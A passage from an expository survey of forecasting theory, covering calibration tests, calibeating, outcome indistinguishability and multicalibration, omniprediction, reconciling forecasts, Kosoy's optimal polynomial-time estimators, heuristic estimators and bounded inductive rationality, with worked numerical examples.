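A test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein can identify the informed one of two forecasters in a fixed number of days. It compares the probabilities that each gave to the weather that occurred. Suppose the true chance of rain each day is either 0.8 or 0.2 and the expert knows which, while a rival says 0.5 every day. After 100 days, the expert's probability for the actual record is typically about 200 million times the rival's. The chance that the rival's probability is ever 100 times the expert's is at most 1%.

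Comparison also has limits, since it can favour the better forecaster without showing that either one is informed. If the rival knows the expert's program and how the tester will compare them, the comparison is another known test, and Sandroni's theorem can apply again. Foster and Vohra also report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that several uninformed forecasters, working independently, can all pass a test designed to detect whether one of them knows the truth.

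Foster and Hart separate expertise from calibration by comparing forecasters. Each day, their method, *calibeating*, replaces another forecaster's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when that forecaster gave the same forecast. If it has rained on 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.8, the method forecasts 0.6. In the long run, its Brier score is lower than the original forecaster's by at least that forecaster's calibration score, whatever the weather and forecasts.

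If the proportions in the invented ten-day record held for 10,000 days, that forecaster's Brier score would still be 0.22, while Foster and Hart's bound guarantees the calibeating method a score of at most about 0.202. The method can score slightly above the refinement score of 0.20 because it has to use the frequency so far instead of the final one. Over *n* days with the same original forecast, this adds at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n* to the sum of squared errors, which is no more than ln *n* + 1.

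The method can also combine several forecasters by grouping days that share the same combination of forecasts. This takes longer because there are more groups. Three forecasters who each use 11 different probabilities can produce 1,331 combinations, and the guaranteed excess falls to 0.02 only after about a million days.

A calibeating forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather, but it relies on the original forecaster's predictions to sort the days into groups. No method can guarantee a Brier score below the original forecaster's refinement score. If the original forecaster says 0.4 every morning, the calibeating forecaster just predicts the overall frequency of rain so far.

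## What is gained when predictions need only pass efficient tests?

Calibeating sorts days by another forecaster's predictions. A forecaster can also sort them by pressure, season or yesterday's weather, and the probability a day gets then depends on the sorting. The invented record of 300 days below leaves out low-pressure days that follow a dry day, to keep the example small.

| Days | Number | Wet | Frequency |
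|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure, after a dry day | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| High pressure, after a wet day | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Low pressure, after a wet day | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |

Suppose that the pressure is high today and it rained yesterday. In the past, it rained on 40% of high-pressure days, on 70% of days after rain, and on 60% of days that were both. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to base the forecast on the *reference class problem*. Picking the smallest group doesn't solve it, because with enough measurements every day is unique and today's group contains only today. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) give a medical example in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*. No two patients have exactly the same history and sequence of vital signs, so nobody can observe how often patients exactly like Alice develop sepsis.

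Even if each day has a true probability of rain, we can't observe it, because each day happens only once. A wet day looks the same whether that probability was 0.6 or 1. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, therefore propose a standard that can be checked, which is that no efficient program can distinguish outcomes simulated from the predictions from the real ones.

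### Outcome indistinguishability

The setting is a population of cases, such as days or patients, from which someone draws one at random. A distinguisher receives a description of the case and either its real outcome or one simulated from the prediction, then accepts or rejects. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable*, with error ε, if every distinguisher *A* in a chosen family satisfies

|P(*A* accepts with the real outcome) − P(*A* accepts with the simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

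Suppose an event is certain in half the cases and impossible in the other half, and no efficient program can tell which cases are which much better than chance. If a predictor always assigns probability 0.5, no efficient test can distinguish outcomes drawn from its predictions from the real outcomes, even though every prediction differs from the true probability by 0.5. Someone forecasting distant digits of pi is probably in much the same position.

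Sandroni's theorem is a problem for testers because it shows that a forecaster can pass without knowing the truth, but here that is the goal. Distinguishers are also less restricted than Sandroni's tests, which must pass every informed forecaster whatever Nature is like. A distinguisher can check a property specific to the actual Nature, such as whether rain is equally common on two kinds of days.

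Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the predictor. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival:

- *No access:* the board sees patients' files and outcomes, but no predictions.
- *Sample access:* it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample.
- *Oracle access:* it can ask for the prediction for any other patient, real or invented.
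- *Code access:* it can read the program itself.

Oracle access adds power only if the board can choose its questions after seeing the patient. If it must ask them all beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers, sample access is enough, provided the family contains a separate distinguisher for each possible summary.

### Multicalibration

A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a list of groups if it is calibrated within each one. The groups may overlap, and a program must be able to check membership efficiently. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced the idea in 2018 to stop a predictor from being right on average but wrong about particular groups of people. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability with sample access, apart from changes in the error allowed.

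To get multicalibration from indistinguishability, take a group *S* and a prediction *v*. Consider the distinguisher that accepts if the case is in *S*, the prediction is *v* and the event happens. Its two acceptance probabilities differ by

P(case in *S* with prediction *v*) × |frequency of the event in those cases − *v*|.

If 10% of all cases are in *S* and have a prediction of 0.8, and the event happens in 60% of those cases, the difference is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.02. A predictor that fools this distinguisher must therefore be nearly calibrated on such cases, unless they are rare.

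In the other direction, any distinguisher that doesn't use randomness defines a group for each outcome and possible prediction, consisting of the cases it would accept with that outcome and prediction. The distinguisher's advantage is at most the sum of the calibration errors in these groups, each weighted by how common the group's cases are, so it has no advantage against a predictor that is calibrated in all of them. Checking whether a case belongs to a group takes one run of the distinguisher, so efficient distinguishers correspond to groups that are efficient to identify.

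With no access, the same argument gives only *multiaccuracy*, a much weaker condition that requires the average prediction in each group to be right. If every case has a true probability of one half, a predictor that outputs 0 or 1 at random will get the averages of large groups about right. A test with sample access can detect the error, since only half the events with a prediction of 1 happen.

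For small groups, the conversion requires the distinguishers' advantage to be very small. Suppose we want calibration to within 0.1 in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, with predictions rounded to ten values. The proof then requires an advantage of at most 0.00005.

### Correcting one failure at a time

Dwork and colleagues construct a predictor that works at any of the four levels:

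1. Start by predicting 0.5 for every case.
2. Look for a distinguisher whose acceptance probabilities for real and simulated outcomes differ by more than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Let Δ be its acceptance probability with real outcomes minus that with simulated ones. Add Δ/2 to the prediction for every case it would accept only if the event happens, and subtract Δ/2 for every case it would accept only if the event doesn't happen. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, then return to step 2.

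To show that this stops, they track the average squared distance between the predictions *p* and Nature's probabilities *p*\*. Nobody can calculate this distance, but we can prove that it shrinks. Let δ be 1 for the cases that step 3 moves in the direction of Δ, −1 for those it moves the other way, and 0 for the rest. The average of (*p*\* − *p*)δ is then Δ. Each correction reduces the squared distance for a case by at least Δ(*p*\* − *p*)δ − Δ²δ²/4, which averages at least Δ² − Δ²/4 = 3Δ²/4. The distance starts at ¼ or less, because no probability is more than ½ away from the starting prediction of 0.5, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 if ε is 0.05. This limit doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is or how many distinguishers there are.

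We now use the 300 days above, treating the frequencies as Nature's probabilities, with two overlapping groups, high-pressure days and days after rain. At first, we check only the average prediction in each group. To keep the example short, each correction removes the whole gap in a group, a larger step than in the general algorithm.

| Correction | High pressure, after dry | High pressure, after wet | Low pressure, after wet | Average squared distance |
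|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0633 |
| High-pressure days: −0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.0567 |
| Days after rain: +0.250 | 0.400 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.0150 |
| High-pressure days: −0.125 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.750 | 0.0046 |
| Days after rain: +0.063 | 0.275 | 0.588 | 0.813 | 0.0020 |
| High-pressure days: −0.031 | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.813 | 0.0013 |

Each correction also changes the other group's average, because the groups share 100 days. From the second correction on, though, each gap is half the previous one. After the fifth, the average for days after rain is off by 0.016, so the process stops if the tolerance is 0.02. If the corrections continued forever, the predictions would approach 0.233, 0.567 and 0.833. These are not the true frequencies, because two averages can't determine three numbers.

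Multicalibration goes further by giving the distinguisher the predictions. The distinguisher can then select the high-pressure days with a prediction of 0.244, on which it rained 20% of the time. Correcting this error and the two similar ones gives predictions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8.

With real data, we have to estimate each distinguisher's advantage from a sample. Collina and colleagues report that the number of cases needed grows like log(number of tests)/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so a million tests need only twice as many cases as a thousand. Multicalibration measured by the average absolute gap needs more cases because it involves so many tests. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that it can take about 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million cases instead of 10,000.

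The search in step 2 is a bigger obstacle. Trying every distinguisher takes too long when the family is large, and finding a group with an error is in general as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding the best rule in a class when no rule fits the data perfectly. Researchers believe agnostic learning is intractable for many classes. The argument above therefore shows that a good predictor exists, but doesn't give a fast way to find it.

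### Simple stand-ins for complicated functions

The idea comes from the theory of pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that efficient programs can't tell from a truly random one, so a nearly deterministic object stands in for a random one. Outcome indistinguishability reverses the roles, using a simple random model to stand in for nature, which may follow complicated deterministic laws.

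In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a general result of this kind, the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma*. Any function, however complicated, has a stand-in that passes every test and is only moderately more complicated than the tests themselves. The correction algorithm shows why, since with sample access each correction adds only two copies of a distinguisher and a little arithmetic to the predictor. Measured in logic gates, a predictor built with 133 corrections is about 400 times as large as a single distinguisher, even if computing Nature's function would take longer than the age of the universe.

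This predictor is larger than the distinguishers it fools. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, point out that, for any fixed ε, every function also has a stand-in that fools distinguishers polynomially larger than the stand-in. They call it a *supersimulator*. The result was implicit in the earlier work on code access.

Suppose the distinguishers may be as large as the cube of the predictor's size. If one of them succeeds, the next correction builds it into the predictor, which makes the predictor larger and allows still larger distinguishers. The number of corrections is limited, so this process must stop. The size at which it stops depends on Nature, so nobody can name a size in advance and then design a Nature that defeats predictors of that size. But if each of 133 corrections cubes the size, the final size is the original raised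 to a power with 64 digits, which is polynomial only in the formal sense.

Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to study which properties of an unknown yes/no function a small circuit can test from a fixed number of examples. They show that any such property approximately depends only on the function's averages within a fixed number of groups, and that a small circuit can sort cases into those groups. Efficient tests therefore measure little beyond group averages, which helps explain why multicalibration is enough for predictions to pass them.

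### When distinguishers can question the predictor

Oracle access makes the predictor grow much faster. Each correction has to include copies of the current predictor to answer the distinguisher's queries about *q* other cases, which multiplies the predictor's size by about 2*q* + 1. With *q* = 10, ten corrections multiply it by about 17 trillion. In general, the size is about *s* × *q*^(1/ε²), up to a constant factor in the exponent, where *s* is the size of a distinguisher. With code access and polynomial-size distinguishers, the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

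Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Their proof uses *cliques*, which are sets of points in a network that are all joined to one another. The best known methods for counting cliques of *k* points in a network of *n* points take a number of steps that grows like a power of *n* proportional to *k*. But counting is easy with help, because

number of *k*-cliques = (sum, over all points, of the (*k* − 1)-cliques among that point's neighbours) / *k*.

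For example, if four points are all joined to each other, each has three neighbours with three links among them, which gives 4 × 3 / 3 = 4 triangles.

In the construction, each case is a network from one of several levels, and its yes/no outcome depends on the number of cliques of that level's size. The distinguisher for each level queries the predictor about the level below, adds up the answers and uses the total to check the outcome. Each distinguisher takes only about *n*³ steps, and a standard technique lets it recover from occasional wrong answers. A predictor that passes all these tests must get the top level right on its own. If counting cliques is as hard as it seems, the predictor's running time must be at least *n* to a power proportional to 1/ε. The upper bound has 1/ε² in the exponent, so the two bounds don't match. A second proof needs only the weaker assumption that efficient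 randomised programs can't solve every problem in PSPACE, but it applies to much smaller values of ε.

With sample access, by contrast, the predictor's size is always at most proportional to *s*/ε². Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the program, since they can run only weaker tests on past predictions. This argument is sound about what auditors might miss, but the proofs use Natures built to be difficult, so they don't show how often queries would reveal errors in an actual risk score.

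### Which decision makers can rely on the predictions?

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives to anyone who acts on predictions. The first, "no surprises", is that the average loss is what the predictions imply, as with Höltgen's umbrella. The second, "no regrets", is that no other rule based on the predictions alone would have done better than acting as if they were the true probabilities.

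Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu measure regret from imperfect predictions with the *calibration decision loss*. This is the largest reduction in average loss that any decision maker could get by replacing each prediction *p* with another number κ(*p*) before acting, when losses are limited to a fixed range. If κ can be any function, no finite record is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss. For example, if predictions never repeat, one wet day with a prediction of 0.5317 isn't enough to tell whether days with that prediction are always wet or wet half the time.

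Gopalan and colleagues therefore restrict the revisions κ to some family, and find that the number of cases needed depends on one property of the family, its *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of predictions for which revisions in the family can produce every possible pattern of values above and below one half.

- If κ must never decrease, the pattern is always "below" up to some point and "above" after it. The VC dimension is 1, so a modest record is enough.
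- If the predictions that κ puts at or above any given level form at most *r* separate intervals, the VC dimension is at most 2*r*. This is the broadest family for which the paper gives efficient methods.
- If κ must change gradually, with a slope of at most 1, no finite record is enough.

The last result is surprising because the same restriction on weights makes smooth calibration easy to check. But a gradual revision can put the revised predictions just above or below one half, in any pattern, on any finite list of predictions. These differences can be as small as one likes and still change what someone does if they act on whether the number is above one half.

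An efficient algorithm can therefore protect decision makers who would consider only revisions that preserve the order of the predictions. A standard method, *Pool Adjacent Violators*, merges neighbouring groups of cases whenever the group with the higher predictions has the lower frequency. For example, if equally many events receive predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and these groups of events happen 10%, 50% and 30% of the time, the method merges the last two groups and predicts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the revised predictions do nearly as well as the best order-preserving revision for every such loss at once.

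If the decision maker is known in advance, a few tests are enough. The umbrella's owner has two options, so the predictions need only be right on average over the days when they lead the owner to carry it and, separately, over the days when they don't. Collina and colleagues call this *decision calibration*. It is most useful when the outcome is complicated but the options are few, as when a doctor must choose among a few treatments based on a prediction of a patient's condition over the next 24 hours.

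These guarantees don't cover people who have information beyond the prediction, such as a barometer reading. Gopalan and Hu explain that multicalibration helps here because it implies *omniprediction*. For every loss in a large family, an omnipredictor does about as well as the best rule in some benchmark class, even though the best rule may differ between losses.

For squared error, the argument is short. Let *m* be the prediction of a rival model, *p* ours and *y* the outcome. Expanding the square gives

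(*m* − *y*)² = (*p* − *y*)² + (*m* − *p*)² − 2(*m* − *p*)(*y* − *p*).

Suppose our predictor gives an event probability *p*, a rival model gives it *m*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the average of (*m* − *p*)(*y* − *p*) is at most ε, our predictor's Brier score exceeds the rival's by at most 2ε. Each rival requires only one such test, so a predictor that passes all the efficient tests of this kind is nearly as accurate as every efficient model. This is the best reason to treat its predictions as true probabilities when computing power is limited.

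### Rich outcomes chosen day by day

Collina and colleagues describe a method that works even when an adversary chooses each outcome in turn, instead of the cases coming from a fixed population. An imaginary bettor spreads stakes over the tests and gradually shifts them towards the tests that Forecaster is failing. Each day, Forecaster chooses a forecast, at random if necessary, so that the bettor's expected gain is zero whatever the outcome. The number of days needed is again about the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by ε².

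Strict multicalibration is harder here too. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that Nature can force a total error of order *T*^(2/3) after *T* rounds if group membership may depend on the forecast. Ordinary calibration is strictly easier, since Forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 2/3.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the online version to outcomes beyond yes or no, such as categories, numbers or lists of numbers. Each day, Forecaster announces a probability distribution over outcomes, and distinguishers compare real outcomes with draws from it. The method builds on defensive forecasting, but it avoids the hard search for a fixed point by finding a way to randomize among forecasts so that the tests gain nothing on average, which recent algorithms can do efficiently. After *T* days, the average error shrinks like 1/√*T*, the best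 possible rate, and the total running time is nearly proportional to *T*.

The tests must come from a family defined by a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The bell-shaped weight in the simplified version of Vovk and colleagues' method is one example. The family can contain infinitely many tests, but it excludes the sharp tests that make ordinary calibration slow when there are many outcomes.

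One example is the rainfall in all 50 US states. The simulated weather has to match the real weather in each state's average rainfall and in how rainfall varies together across states, so a storm in Massachusetts usually reaches Rhode Island too. It must also match after weighting days by any linear combination of the measurements available beforehand. Rainfall is scaled so that the squares of the 50 amounts add up to at most 1. For measurements and weights of length 1, the error after *T* days is at most about 6.9/√*T*, or 0.07 after 10,000 days. That is a loose guarantee, because the heaviest rain allowed, spread evenly, would be only 0.14 per state. Each day's distribution contains just 51 possible rainfall maps. A meteorologist would notice at once that real weather is more varied, but tests based only on averages and pairwise products don't detect the difference.

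### Can incompatible predictions all pass?

Two forecasters predict the chance of rain using the same record of 300 days. The first uses only the pressure and says 0.4 on high-pressure days and 0.8 on the others. The second uses only the previous day's weather and says 0.7 after rain and 0.2 after a dry day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but for a high-pressure day after rain, the first says 0.4 and the second says 0.7. Gopalan and Hu note that such forecasts don't contradict each other, because they are averages over different groups, but this is little help to someone who has to act on one of them.

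Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein respond in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that the disagreement itself supplies a test. Their method, as summarised in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), is to find a group of cases on which the two predictors differ substantially, correct one of them to match the actual average there, and repeat. On the 100 high-pressure days after rain, the frequency was 0.6, so the first forecaster moves from 0.4 to 0.6. On high-pressure days after a dry day, it moves from 0.4 to 0.2. The two forecasters now differ by at most 0.1 on any day, and the first is more accurate than before.

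The test for beating a rival model limits how much two forecasters can disagree if both pass it. Let *p* and *r* be their predictions. If each forecaster passes the test built from the other's predictions, the averages of (*r* − *p*)(*y* − *p*) and (*p* − *r*)(*y* − *r*) are both at most ε. These expressions add up to (*p* − *r*)², so the average squared difference between the predictions is at most 2ε. In the example, the averages are 0.033 and 0.013, so both forecasters fail if ε is 0.01. This limit resembles Dawid's theorem that two forecasters who pass every computable test must eventually agree, but it holds for a finite population and needs only two tests.

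Two predictors that agree can still both be far from the truth. If outcomes are determined but look random, all efficient predictors may agree on 0.5 for events that are already certain or impossible. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn an incorrect model whose errors efficient inspection can't detect. If a faster computer or a new instrument later reveals those errors, they propose adding the new measurements and distinguishers and continuing to correct the same predictor. So the predictions are as good as true probabilities only for users whose information and computing power the tests cover.

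*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. That is reasonable if a probability is a model's prediction, since different models can then give different answers. But somebody still has to choose a model when a decision depends on it, and the guarantees in this section hold only on average. If ε is 0.005, two predictors can pass each other's tests even though one predicts 0 and the other 1 for 1% of patients, whose treatment could depend on which predictor is used.

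## Can a bounded reasoner judge mathematical claims without a market of traders?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction gives no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. Most of the alternatives have narrower goals, and some are more informative about the questions they cover.

### The best estimate an efficient program can make

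Kosoy (2016) opens *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* with a bet. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, bringing it to a little under a quarter. At these odds, betting on "prime" is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1/11, so this is a good bet, even though it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

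To define a good estimate, Kosoy assumes a probability distribution over yes/no questions for each size *k*. An estimator *P* is a program that gives each question a probability in time polynomial in *k*. It is *optimal* if every other such program *Q* satisfies

average of (*P* − truth)² ≤ average of (*Q* − truth)² + ε(*k*),

where ε(*k*) may depend on *Q* but shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k*. In other words, no efficient rival has a noticeably better Brier score. Strictly, the licence plate falls outside this definition. Programs can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would hardly ever be unsure.

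A better example uses a *one-way function*, which scrambles a string of bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The reasoner sees a scrambled string and a random selection of positions, and estimates the probability that the original string has an odd number of 1s in those positions. If no two strings have the same scrambled version, the scrambled string determines the answer. Kosoy proves that always answering 0.5 is optimal, because a program that did noticeably better would provide a way to reverse the function.

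Optimal estimators are calibrated because a rival estimator could otherwise correct them. Suppose an estimator gives 4% of the questions a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, with an average of 0.75, but the answer is yes for only 60% of them. A rival can copy the estimator and subtract 0.15 from every estimate in this range, which reduces the average squared error by 0.04 × 0.15² = 0.0009. If no rival can reduce the error by more than ε, then in a range that contains a fraction α of the questions, the gap between the average estimate and the actual frequency of yes answers is at most √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the gap in this example could be at most 0.05. The guarantee is weaker for probabilities that the estimator rarely uses, because α is smaller.

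The rival also needs the amount to subtract, which can differ from one size to the next. Kosoy's theorem therefore allows programs a short *advice string* that depends on *k* but not on the particular question.

Kosoy shows more generally that an optimal estimator's errors are almost uncorrelated with the output of any efficient program. Predictions that fool efficient distinguishers have a similar property. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also nearly agree on average.

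### When does an optimal estimator exist?

Every problem has an optimal estimator, given enough advice and a looser standard for how ε shrinks. The advice for each size is the best program of a certain length, but there may be no way to compute that advice.

A more useful theorem covers problems for which a program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, the program can choose two primes and multiply them, and the question can be whether the smaller prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to answer, but the program can compute the answer from the primes it chose. Kosoy's estimator generates many such examples, tries every short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error.

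With a limit of a million steps per run, the algorithm tries about a million programs of up to 19 bits on 130,321 examples. A standard inequality for random samples implies that, with 99% probability, the chosen program's average squared error is within 0.02 of the lowest among these programs. This guarantee holds at a finite time, but the search can take more than 10¹⁷ steps, and a 19-bit program can't do much.

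Without advice, some natural problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the only question of each size *k* is whether the binary digit of pi at position 2^*k* is a 1. At every size, either a program that always says 0 or one that always says 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both programs at every large size, so it has to work out the digit, and saying 0.5 is not optimal. This is Kosoy's argument applied to pi.

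If the questions of size *k* instead cover all the positions between 2^*k* and 2^(*k*+1), 0.5 is the optimal estimate as long as no efficient program can predict the digits. The right estimate depends on which questions one groups together, as MacFie argued about single mathematical questions.

### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a single quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, except that it gives an answer before anyone has found a proof. If it has estimates for two events and no argument that connects them, it treats the events as independent.

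Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Up to a million, about one number in ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there are about 1,000,000 / 13.8² ≈ 5,239 pairs. Further arguments then change the estimate:

| Argument | Multiply by | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independence only | | 5,239 |
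| If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too | 2 | 10,478 |
| If *x* is prime, 3 divides *x* + 2 half the time, not a third | 3/4 | 7,859 |
| If *x* is prime, 5 divides *x* + 2 a quarter of the time, not a fifth | 15/16 | 7,367 |
| The same correction for all larger primes | 0.939 | 6,917 |

Together, the corrections raise the estimate by about 32%. Smaller numbers are prime more often than one time in 13.8, and allowing for this brings the estimate to about 8,250. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

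The same reasoning gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes, a conjecture that was unproved in 2022. But it also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone points out that one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities account for bad luck but not for arguments that nobody has noticed yet. They therefore don't require the estimates to be calibrated.

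They do require a kind of coherence. The estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and if there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate should be too. Neither irrelevant arguments nor the order of the arguments should change an estimate. They knew of no estimator that had all the properties on their list.

Simple methods, such as treating claims as independent, fail even for coin tosses. If three fair coins are tossed, the claims "coin 1 or coin 2 landed heads" and "coin 2 or coin 3 landed heads" each have probability 3/4. If they were independent, exactly one of them would be true with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The correct probability is 1/4, because both claims are true whenever coin 2 lands heads. An estimator can correct this error by tracking correlations, but the one Christiano and colleagues constructed often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

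Even an ideal estimator can become less accurate after hearing a valid argument. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each 1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, like the adversary in Demski's trolling argument. As a partial defence, Christiano and colleagues hope that once the estimator has seen a good argument, such as the one about twin primes, no collection of misleading arguments would move it far from the resulting estimate.

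A logical inductor wouldn't change its price for the twin prime conjecture in response to this argument until similar arguments had led to good predictions. A heuristic estimator should accept the argument immediately, but nobody has stated general rules that separate good arguments from bad ones.

### Errors that the estimator can't predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit should count as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate reaches the correct value, 78.

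If the estimator's estimate is 90 before it reads any proof, it should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90 on average. If it expected 90.5, it should already have raised its estimate to 90.5. This property, *iterated estimation*, resembles the condition that protects a radical probabilist from Dutch books.

A second property, *error orthogonality*, requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error in estimating one quantity, *Y*, and its estimate of another, *X*. If it predicted that its estimate of *Y* would be too low whenever its estimate of *X* was high, it could improve the estimate of *Y* by adding some multiple of its estimate of *X*.

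An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation merely by having a special rule for questions about its own output. The 2024 paper therefore also considers *accuracy*, which requires the estimator's actual errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This is close to Kosoy's condition on errors, but uses a short list of predictors instead of all efficient programs.

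Finding an accurate estimator can be too hard even when the list of predictors is short. One example is estimating the average product of several variables that jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Finding a linear combination of the predictors that is accurate for this problem is *#P-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Approximate accuracy is easier, and the paper gives efficient methods for it under some assumptions about the predictors.

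### Doing as well as random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the group behind both papers, sets a goal that is easier to check. One can estimate a program's average output by running it on random inputs. With 1/ε² runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimator can do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the program's structure, if it has a suitable explanation of that structure that is no longer than a fixed multiple of the program's description.

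Such an estimator must not generalise from examples. Suppose its only argument supports an estimate of 0 for the program's average output, and it then runs the program on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. The estimator may count only the hundred inputs it checked, so with *n*-bit inputs its estimate is 100/2^*n*. To estimate 1, it needs an explanation of why the program always prints 1. In logical induction, by contrast, a good record is enough without an explanation.

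Explanations can greatly reduce the work of estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a program prints 1 if three independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition has a probability of one in a million. Its average output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that average by running the program would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million samples.

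In other cases, structure helps less. Suppose an explanation shows that only the first 10 bits of the input matter, and that the outputs for their 1,024 possible values are as irregular as coin tosses. An estimator with time for 512 runs can compute half of these outputs and count the rest as 0.5 each. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for random sampling. Because of such cases, the general goal is only to match sampling.

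The first version of the principle had a loophole, since an explanation could simply state the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore gives the program a second input, chosen at random, and requires good estimates on average over that input's possible values. The word "mechanistic", meant to rule out disguised sampling, still has no formal definition.

In 2025, the group reported an estimator that matches sampling on a geometric problem. Given many random planes through the centre of a sphere, it estimates how much of the surface lies on the chosen side of every plane. It takes the planes one at a time and replaces the exact region with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree. In 100 dimensions, given the time needed for a million samples, it uses polynomials of degree 3. The group also had an algorithm and a proof sketch for random neural networks, and partial results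 for networks with one trained layer. These results were still unpublished.

### Choosing instead of forecasting

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces probabilities with choices. In each round, an agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then receives it. The agent never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

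One reason for this approach is that rewards can depend on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent cannot choose consistently here, because it would know the value of both options, and therefore which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other.

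The theory judges the agent against a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- *No overestimation:* in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage:* if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The total of rewards minus promises over these tests must fall without limit.

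Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take either the binary digit of pi at position 2^*t* or a known payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the payment in every round. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, it earns 0.01 more than it promises on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 when the payment is 0.3, and the same argument works for any promise below 0.5.

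The first condition requires the agent to also earn what it estimates, an average of at least (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6. The agent must therefore take the digit when the payment is 0.3 and the payment when it is 0.7, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Similar reasoning shows that the agent almost always takes the safe 0.5 when the alternative is the option that depends on its own choice.

The construction uses an auction, although the definition involves no market. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*.

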